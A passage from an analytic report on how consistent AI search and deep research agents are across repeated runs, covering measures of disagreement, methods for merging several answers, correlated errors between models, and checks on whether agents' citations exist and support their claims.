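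The studies also differ on whether content or sources vary more. Zhai and colleagues' reports varied more in their findings than in their citations, while Pykälä and Kaski's shared more names than links. The steady search service probably explains much of this difference. Zhai and colleagues' reports also cited only six or seven pages each and answered questions that had a definite answer.

### Making runs more alike

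Zhai and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation in a larger model accessed through an API. Lowering the temperature did not help. Disagreement between answers was 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.70 at temperature 0.

Instead, they made the model write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed form. The reasoning form has fields for established facts, open questions, next searches, and contradictions or uncertainties. They also had the agent draft several independent sets of queries in the early steps and send only the queries that appeared in every set. If the sets had nothing in common, it used the first one. They tested these changes at temperature 1 on 20 harder questions, with ten runs each:

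| Remedy (data: Zhai and colleagues) | Accuracy | Disagreement in answers | In findings | In citations | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Fixed form for summaries | 28% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fixed form for reasoning | 32% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Both forms | 36% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shared early queries | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
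| All of these | 36% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Overall disagreement fell from 0.69 to 0.47, a reduction of about a third. The researchers call this a 22% reduction, but 22 is the drop in percentage points. Even after the improvement, two runs gave different answers 38% of the time. The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but 20 questions are too few to establish it.

The fixed forms take little effort and are worth trying. Keeping only the shared queries is riskier because it removes unusual queries along with bad ones. If every set includes "Corvane bus fare increase 2026" and only one includes "Corvane Transit Board fare table", the agent will drop the query most likely to expose the newspaper's misprint, and the runs will agree more but still be wrong.

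### Unsteady agents and hard questions

The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to sort questions into those an agent always, sometimes or never gets right. Fu and colleagues did this by running agents twice on each of 3,197 questions. GPT-4o was right in exactly one of the two runs on 8.32% of questions. The figure was 8.74% for RE-Searcher, a much smaller model that they trained to state a goal before each search and then judge whether the results met it. A version of the same base model that had learned only the output format scored about 8 points higher than RE-Searcher on this measure, meaning it was less consistent.

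Such counts are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting a question right each time, the question has an 81% chance of being in the "always" group after two runs (0.9²), but only a 35% chance after ten (0.9¹⁰).

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure that medical researchers and psychologists have long used, the intraclass correlation. The researchers work at You.com, the company whose search service Zhai and colleagues used. The measure separates two reasons why an agent's results vary, which are that some questions are harder than others and that the agent is unsteady on the same question:

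intraclass correlation = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)

Suppose three agents each look up four fares, four times. All three are right half the time:

| Agent | Brackwater | Corvane | Dunmere | Glenport | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Mixed | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 0.63 |
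| Unsteady | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 |

For the mixed agent, the success rates of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.75 have a variance of 0.208. The variance within a question is 0 for Brackwater and Dunmere and 0.25 for the other two, or 0.125 on average. The correlation is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.125) ≈ 0.63. A developer could improve the steady agent by finding out what goes wrong with Corvane and Dunmere. The unsteady agent isn't especially weak on any one question, and the result of one run does little to predict the next.

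Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their models 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA (tasks that need reasoning and tools) and FRAMES (questions that need facts from several documents). On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with search was right 6.6% of the time and had a correlation of 0.30. GPT-5 with search was right 44.2% of the time and had a correlation of 0.63. The researchers take the higher correlation as a sign that GPT-5 was also more consistent.

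That conclusion is doubtful. For answers marked right or wrong, the chance that one run is right and another wrong is twice the variance within questions. By that calculation, two runs of GPT-4o differed about 9% of the time and two runs of GPT-5 about 19%. GPT-4o was steadier because it got nearly every question wrong, which also lowered its correlation by leaving little variance between questions.

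The measure can also make an agent look less steady than it is. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy (77.3%) and the lowest correlation (0.50), compared with 63.5% and 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. GPT-5's runs differed more often, about 18% of the time compared with 13%, but much of the gap in correlation came from its success rates varying less from question to question. In the 64 runs, any attempt that took more than two minutes counted as wrong, and a model graded the answers, so slow servers and inconsistent grading may account for some of the variation.

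*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring each question separately. If an agent is right with probability *p*, its consistency on that question is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent is always right or always wrong, and 0 if it is right half the time. An agent that is right 90% of the time on every question scores 0.64, although its intraclass correlation would be 0. For developers who want to know whether users will get the same result twice, this score or the chance that two runs differ is the better measure. The intraclass correlation is more useful for judging how well a benchmark separates easy questions from hard ones.

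### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on what they are for. The intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest. Estimates from only two runs were too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64.

To estimate accuracy, it is better to add questions than repeats. With *n* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

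(variance between questions) / n + (variance within questions) / (n × T)

Running each question more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same question. Adding questions also reduces the error that comes from differences between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

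Comparing two versions of an agent on the same questions can take many repeats. For their 500 programming tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each version needs about nine full runs to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 to detect 1 point. A benchmark of 100 questions with equally variable results would need roughly 44 runs to detect a 2-point difference. Many published comparisons use one run. When Mehta drew one run per question for each of the four models, their ranking was wrong 29.3% of the time.

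Rare errors also take many runs to find. If an agent leaves out Glenport in 10% of its runs, there is a 73% chance that the error won't appear in three runs and a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Harmless and harmful differences

A disagreement score counts every difference equally. If two runs give Glenport's new fare as $2.00, but one cites the fare table and the other the council's minutes, their citation disagreement is 1, even though the user learns the same thing from both. Gupta and colleagues' results show a milder form of this problem. Their agent found the expected page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for only 50.9%, but some of the runs that missed the page may have found the answer elsewhere.

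Comparing the wording of answers is not much better. In the same test, pairs of answers scored 0.90 on average for similar meaning but only 0.49 for matching words, so comparing exact text would raise many false alarms. A high score for meaning can also hide a real conflict. When two runs were asked what a development sandbox is, one answer stated that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and the other that they "can be reset, with caution". The sentences share most of their words, but a user who believed the wrong one could make a serious mistake.

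Gupta and colleagues had a model sort 1,454 pairs of runs that followed the same search path but gave different answers. In 840 pairs one answer was more complete than the other, 185 pairs contained contradictory facts, and 429 were unclear. Differences in completeness need a closer look because the shorter answer can lack harmless background or an entire city. For the bus question, a developer could reduce each answer to a list of cities, old fares, new fares and starting dates, and compare the lists. This would remove differences in links and phrasing but still reveal a wrong date or the omission of Glenport.

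Runs that agree can still be wrong. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions where their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41% to 65% where they followed four or more. But on 5.5% to 10% of all questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two sequences and most of them gave the wrong answer. Such cases made up 61% of errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% for Llama, the least consistent. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the grading rejected some correct answers over details such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

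The more consistent an agent's answers are, the fewer of its mistakes repeated runs will expose, and the less voting can help. To catch errors that every run shares, such as Corvane's misprinted fare, the developer has to include some test questions with known answers.

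## Combining several answers to the same question

When several runs give different answers, an aggregator has to turn them into one. The extra runs often include a correct answer that a single run would have missed, but this helps only if the aggregator can pick it out. Extra runs also use capacity that could have gone to other questions.

### What repetition costs

A system that can run eight agents can give each one a different question or give them all the same question. If each run is right 70% of the time, eight agents working on different questions will answer 5.6 questions correctly on average, while eight working on the same question can answer at most one.

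When other users are waiting, running one question five times is therefore better than running five different questions once each only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points. A single run is then worth 0.70 − 0.30*c* on average. Five independent runs with a majority vote can be right 84% of the time (calculated below), so each of the five contributes (0.84 − 0.16*c*)/5. The two values are equal when *c* is about 2.

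If the system has spare capacity, running an agent several times at once costs more money but doesn't take much longer. Lee, Yen and colleagues measured this in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. On BrowseComp, one run by the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash cost about 5 cents and took 185 seconds. Eight runs at once cost 38 cents and took 261 seconds, the duration of the slowest run.

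### Five ways to merge

Suppose five runs look up Corvane's new fare. Three open the newspaper article with the misprint and report $2.20. The other two open the transit board's fare table and report the correct fare, $2.30.

| Method | What the aggregator uses | What happens with Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The final answers | It picks $2.20, by three votes to two |
| Highest stated confidence | A score that each run gives its own answer | It picks $2.30 only if a run that read the fare table gives the highest score |
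| Verifier | A new search for evidence about each proposed answer | It will probably find the fare table and reject $2.20 |
| Model that reads the final answers | The answers, with any explanations and links | It can prefer the transit board to a newspaper if the answers name their sources |
| Model that inspects the runs | The searches and pages behind each answer | It can see that three runs relied on the same article |

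Some systems combine two of these methods in a weighted vote, which adds up the confidence scores of all the runs that gave the same answer.

### The arithmetic of voting

Take a question with one right answer and one wrong one, such as whether passengers in Dunmere paid more in 2026. If each of five independent runs is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

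With p = 0.7 this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84%.

Parallel runs are rarely independent. Suppose five runs are each right 70% of the time, but on half of the questions all five copy the same search result. On those questions, a majority vote is no more accurate than one run. On the other half, where the runs are independent, the vote is right 84% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.77, so copying halves the gain from voting, from 14 percentage points to 7.

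If each run is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong runs give the same answer, the same formula gives 32%, so voting makes the system worse. But a question about an exact fare has many possible wrong answers, so the correct one can win with only two votes. In the next table, each run is still right 40% of the time, and ties are broken at random.

| How the wrong answers fall | Chance that the most common answer is right |
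|---|---|
| All wrong runs give the same answer | 32% |
| Wrong runs are equally likely to give either of two answers | 45% |
| No two wrong runs give the same answer | 71% |

This is why voting can help even on very hard questions. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tests agents on questions about figures in nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, and the leading agents averaged only 34.1%. A plurality vote across four runs, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority, still helped, and it helped weaker agents more.

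Voting also requires a way to tell which answers are the same. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, and in *Aviary* (2024), voting added about 20 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Voting can lower success on open-ended tasks. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents proposed several next actions at each step and took the most popular one. On one set of web tasks, success fell from 22.6% with a single proposal to 15.1% with twenty, probably because agents worded the same action differently and split the vote. On another set, success rose from 38.8% with a single proposal to 43.2% with ten, and using twenty brought no further improvement.

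For the bus question, the aggregator should vote on each city separately. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of getting any one city right, independently of the others. Then 43% of runs will get all eight right, so a correct complete list may be in the minority. A vote among five runs is right on each city at least 99% of the time, so the whole list is right about 93% of the time. Shared errors such as Corvane's misprint would lower that figure.

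### A comparison of merging methods

Lee and colleagues ran three open models eight times on each question from six benchmarks, then merged the runs in different ways. The same model usually did the research and the merging. Their own method, AggAgent, gives the merging model the question and some statistics about each run, such as the number of steps. The model can then read the final answers, search a run's record for keywords and read any part of it in full, but it cannot search the web.

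These scores are for GLM-4.7-Flash. DeepSearchQA requires complete sets of answers, while HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long responses, which a model judge graded against a list of criteria.

| Method (data: Lee and colleagues) | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 27.4 | 32.4 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Majority vote of eight | 32.7 | – | – | – |
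| Highest stated confidence | 51.3 | 35.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 |
| Model that reads the final answers | 53.3 | 46.0 | 15.7 | 36.8 |
| Model that reads a summary of each run | 55.3 | 47.3 | 7.4 | 31.7 |
| AggAgent | 56.0 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 45.3 |
| Best of the eight runs | 58.7 | 64.0 | 40.9 | 49.8 |

The last row is the score an aggregator would get if it always chose the best run. For questions with a single answer, this is called pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs is correct. Developers sometimes report pass@k as a product's accuracy, but a user receives only the answer the system selects, which may be wrong even when another run was correct.

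On BrowseComp, majority voting captured about a sixth of the possible gain, while AggAgent captured about nine-tenths. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence did almost as well as AggAgent and needed no further model. BrowseComp questions list many conditions, so an agent that finds the right answer can see that it meets them all. Stated confidence was less reliable on DeepSearchQA, and for long reports it had essentially no relation to quality.

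The top three methods on BrowseComp are hard to separate, because 53.3% and 56.0% differ by only four questions out of 150. AggAgent's advantage is clearer across all six benchmarks, where it averaged 47.9 with GLM, compared with 42.6 for the model that read only the final answers. The lead was smaller with two larger models, at 3.1 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 2.4 for MiniMax-M2.5. Hiding the runs' reasoning from AggAgent lowered its score by 2.8 points with GLM and barely changed it with MiniMax, so the method should also work with products that hide their models' reasoning.

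Voting does not work for long reports, since no two are the same. Choosing one report also loses material when each covers something the others missed. AggAgent writes a new report from the best parts of all eight reports, and for GLM this raised the score on ResearchRubrics by 8 points and on HealthBench-Hard by 19. Most of the gain on HealthBench-Hard probably came from the extra round of writing. With only two runs, AggAgent scored 24.5, more than the better of the two (21.3), and six more runs added only 3.5 points. The researchers did not test one run followed by a rewrite, which would take much less compute.

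Merging eight runs with AggAgent added only 5.7% to their cost on average, compared with 3.7% for reading just the final answers and 41% for summarizing every run first. Including the runs themselves, the system costs more than eight times as much as a single attempt.

Lee and colleagues also examined cases where at least one MiniMax run was right but AggAgent's answer was wrong. In 13 of 19 such cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, AggAgent had found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it, so better search tools would not have fixed those errors.

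An aggregator that writes its own answer can occasionally be right when every run is wrong, by combining correct pieces from several runs. When MiniMax, the stronger model, merged GLM's runs, the system scored 72.7% on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, compared with a pass@8 of 72.0%. The difference is one question, so such cases can't be common.

### Recognizing a correct answer

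Other studies find a larger gap between the answers that agents produce and the ones they select. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave agents a large set of tools for many kinds of work and tested them on several types of task, including web search. These are the search results for two of the five models in this test:

| Method (data: Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next |
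|---|---|---|
| One run | 26.6% | 18.6% |
| At least one of four runs right (pass@4) | 38.2% | 31.2% |
| Majority vote of four | 34.6% | 26.0% |
| The model compares its runs in pairs and keeps the winner | 32.7% | 25.1% |

Across all five models, voting captured between 29% and 69% of the possible gain. More runs did not close the gap. In coding and tool-use tasks, where Li and colleagues tested up to 16 runs, pass@k kept rising while the benefit of voting leveled off.

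Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the search runs, and it did surprisingly badly. Given only one run to judge, it accepted between 19% and 48% of the correct answers, depending on which model had produced them, so a strong model is evidently not always a reliable verifier. They suspect that models find it easier to judge their own work than an unfamiliar record.

A verifier that does its own searching can be more useful. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, turned a search agent into a verifier by changing its instructions. Given a proposed answer, the verifier searched for evidence on each condition in the question and gave a confidence score. The method relies on answers being easier to check than to find. One BrowseComp question asks for a 1992 video game and describes other games in its series, including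 the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take dozens of searches, but each clue is easy to look up once someone proposes a title. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the open model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 search calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one.

A vote of eight GLM-4.5 runs scored 35.7%. A vote of 32 runs raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more calls. Verifying the original eight answers and weighting each vote by the verifier's score raised it to 45% with about 100 more calls. The sample had 100 questions, so the verifier's lead over the 32-run vote could be chance, but the verifier needed far fewer extra calls. A second model, K2, showed the same pattern, scoring about 10% with a vote of eight, 15.2% with a vote of 32, and 18% with eight runs and a verifier.

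Checking an answer saves less work when the question is easier to answer. On GAIA, K2 needed 6.2 calls to solve a problem and 5.8 to check it. On a fourth benchmark, Zeng and colleagues left the verifier out because checking was about as hard as solving. Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba built for long searches, was a poor verifier, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its answers. With 16 runs and this verifier, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 43% to 69%.

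The bus question is only partly suited to a verifier. A verifier can confirm that Brackwater's fare went from $2.40 to $2.60 by reading a page or two, but confirming that no city is missing from the list takes about as much work as answering the original question, because the verifier has to look up the cities that the answer left out.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Runs of the same search agent tend to fail on the same questions. GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27.4% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in a single run. If every run had that chance on every question, independently, at least one of eight would be right 92% of the time (1 − 0.726⁸). The measured figure was 58.7%. The results in *Agentic Aggregation* also show that two runs both failed on 62.14% of the questions, which gives the correlation between their errors:

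(0.6214 − 0.7258²) / (0.7258 × 0.2742) ≈ 0.48

A value of 0 would mean that the two runs fail independently, and a value of 1 would mean that they always fail together. The same calculation gives 0.58 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.57 for MiniMax-M2.5. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are harder than others for any agent, and part may arise because the runs share search results and gaps in the model's knowledge.

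Experiments without web search suggest that using several models helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, they would match a third of the time by chance. Two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer matched more often than others, and so did more accurate models.

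In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models added to a vote can outvote the strongest one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. No vote can get those right, because a vote can only return an answer that some model gave. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted about 2.3%, so checking models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. In a smaller test with 15 models, errors were only slightly more correlated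 within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.46), and on harder questions the correlations were nearly equal (0.40 and 0.38).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

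p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 13.0% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts that to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 20% of false claims cuts it to 9.8%. In this example, a modest gain in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a substantial gain in diversity does.

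Gorbett and colleagues found similar results. They tested 15 open models and read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Mixing models still makes sense when they are about equally good. In that case, Chen found that answers from a diverse group were better than repeated answers from models with highly correlated errors. Giving models different jobs can also help, as when GLM-4.5 checked answers for Tongyi.

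None of these experiments tested search agents that used different search engines. Different engines could matter more than different models when the shared error comes from a web page. If one engine ranks the misprinted article about Corvane first, any model using that engine may repeat the mistake, while another engine may lead the same model to the fare table. This is plausible because Amani and colleagues found that chatbots' search tools favor different sites. Developers could test it by running the same agent several times with one engine, then the same number of times with the runs split between two engines.

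### Reading agreement and disagreement

Agreement between runs is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. The table uses the earlier example of five runs that are each right 70% of the time on a question with one possible wrong answer. It shows how often the majority is right for each vote split, first when the runs are independent and then when all five copy one search result on half of the questions.

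| Votes | Independent runs | All five copy one result on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 74% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 70% |

When runs can copy their answers from one page, a four-to-one vote is more trustworthy than a unanimous one, because the dissenting answer shows that not all five runs copied it. A three-to-two vote takes five times the work of a single run but is no more reliable.

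Measured results can be worse than the table suggests. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people, mostly students in a graduate course, collected 50 answers per question from older OpenAI models. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement was barely a sign of correctness. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases when it reasoned step by step. These models had no web search and the questions were multiple-choice, so the rates won't carry over to current search agents. The results do show that agreement can be weaker evidence of correctness in a more consistent model.

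Asking about the opposite claim as well can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error, and a tester can detect this without knowing the right answer. A developer could ask separate runs whether Dunmere's fare rose in 2026 and whether it stayed the same all year. The check misses consistent errors, such as accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

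Disagreement is often more informative, and the pattern matters:

| Pattern across five runs | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Three list Dunmere and two leave it out | The runs disagree about whether the November vote counts | Settle the definition and check the starting date |
| Four give Corvane's fare as $2.20 from one article, and one gives $2.30 from the fare table | A shared bad source | Compare the sources and ignore the vote count |
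| Five runs give five different old fares for Hallin | None of them found good evidence | Search in a different way, or report that the fare is unknown |
| All five agree and cite separate origins | The answer is probably right | Stop |

Ding found agreement more useful for deciding where to put further effort than as a measure of confidence. A system can start with three runs and add a fourth or fifth only if no answer has three votes yet. With two possible answers, this always gives the same result as running all five and taking the majority. If each run is right 70% of the time, it takes 3.9 runs on average, though users wait longer when the first three disagree. The rule would also stop after three runs if all of them had opened the misprinted article, so at least one should start from a different search engine or go straight to the operator's own site.

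## Checking that citations exist and support their claims

A reader can verify a cited claim only if the link leads to a page that contains it, and many links in agents' answers do not. Developers can find most of these failures with a few checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

### Six checks on one sentence

Suppose an answer to the bus question includes this sentence: "Brackwater raised its single fare from $2.40 to $2.60 in April 2026, after the city cut its bus subsidy." The words "April 2026" link to the transit agency's current fare table, which gives $2.60 as the price from April 1, 2026 and doesn't mention the old fare.

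| Check | How to do it | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address work? | Request the page | Yes |
| If not, did it ever exist? | Look for a copy in a web archive | Not needed |
| Did the agent retrieve the page in this run? | Search the run's log for the address | Yes |
| Is the page on the subject? | Read it | Yes, it lists Brackwater's bus fares |
| Does it support the exact claim? | Compare every figure, date and condition | Partly: it gives the new fare and the date, but not the old fare |
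| Is anything important left uncited? | Look for factual claims without a link | Yes, the subsidy cut |

A program can do the first three checks on its own. The third is easy to overlook because a link can pass the first two by luck. If the agent wrote the address from memory, the page may well exist, but the agent didn't read it during the run and can't have taken the claim from it. The last three checks need a person or a model judge.

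Two ratios summarize the results. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited pages, counting only claims that need a citation. The Brackwater sentence makes four claims (the old fare, the new fare, the date and the subsidy cut) and its link supports two of them, so its recall is 50%. Its precision is 100% if partial support counts and 0% if it doesn't.

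The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) include a label for partial support. The judge also records separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

### Invented and dead links

For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected more than 200,000 links from AI systems with web search. They requested each link and counted it as not resolving if the connection failed or it returned any error other than "access forbidden", which usually means that a site is blocking programs.

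They then looked up the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it had none, they treated the link as invented:

invented links = links that do not resolve − dead links

These are five of the ten systems for which they made this calculation:

| System (data: Rao and colleagues) | Links | Do not resolve | Dead | Invented |
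|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 3% to 13% of links were invented and 5% to 18% did not resolve. These ranges are based on about 23,000 links, a small part of the collection. Most of the rest, 168,021 links, came from three newer models answering experts' questions. For these, the researchers report only the share that did not resolve, which ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took those links from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the answers never cited, so the newer models' rates may reflect out-of-date search results more than bad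 citations.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than ordinary search models do (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's deep research agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary search models. The difference may therefore be specific to Gemini.

For four OpenAI search models, the archive had no copy of any address that failed, so none of the failed links counted as dead. The researchers suspect that these models sometimes wrote addresses without retrieving the pages. That would be a different fault from citing an old search result, and a fresher search index would not fix it. The samples are small, though. GPT-4.1's 5.4% is about 18 links.

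The archive is also an imperfect test. Many real pages were never archived, and a dead link to one of them counts as invented. Rao and colleagues' figures for invented links could therefore be too high, although their paper calls them lower bounds. For example, if Brackwater's agency moved an unarchived fare table, a link to the old address would look invented. The test can also miss invented links, because some sites redirect any unknown address to their home page, which makes the link appear to work.

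The researchers wrote a small program called urlhealth and gave it to three models answering 435 questions. The models could use it to check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. The researchers used a real browser to open a sample of 600 such links from an earlier run and found that 11% were dead. If that rate holds, up to about 2% of all links could be dead without the program detecting it. With a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still bad because the model kept returning addresses the program had already flagged.

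This experiment measured only whether links work. A model could pass by replacing an invented address with a working link to an irrelevant page.

Rao and colleagues suggest preventing invented links by letting an agent cite only pages it has visited. One way to do this is to number each page as it arrives and have the model cite the number, which a program then turns into an address. The model could still attach the wrong number to a claim.

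### Working links that don't support the claim

Unsupported claims are much more common than broken links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on questions from a set of 130. Each model wrote a report with links. A program paired every sentence with its citations and opened the cited pages. A model judge then decided whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the sentence. A sentence failed the support check if the page contradicted its claim, did not mention it or left it uncertain.

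| Model (data: Onweller and colleagues) | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
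| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are based on few reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below the older Opus 4.5.

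The number of questions per model is uncertain. The leading models produced a cited report for 83.3%, 90.0%, 93.3%, 96.7% or 100% of questions. Some of these percentages are impossible with 130 questions, but all are possible with 30. If each model answered only 30, small differences between models could easily be chance, but the gap between the share of links that work and the share of claims that are supported is too wide for that.

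The rule for pairing sentences with links may have lowered the support scores. When a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. Suppose a report has one sentence each on Brackwater's fares, passenger numbers and new buses, followed by a single link to the fare table. The program would count one supported claim and two unsupported ones. A reader might instead say that the citation is sound but the other two sentences lack one, which is still a fault in the report.

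Cutting pages short may also have lowered the support scores. The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, when it checked whether the page was relevant. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether they also shortened pages for the support check. If they did, a fare on the third page of a PDF would have counted as missing. The relevance check would have been affected little, because the start of a page usually shows what it is about. Shortened pages could therefore produce high relevance and low support, and only a new check on the full pages would show how much of the gap they explain.

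### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. This table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls (data: Onweller and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
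| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, though at every depth at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages. The paper gives the average fall as 42%, but this is in percentage points (the mean of 62 and 22). The relative falls were 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

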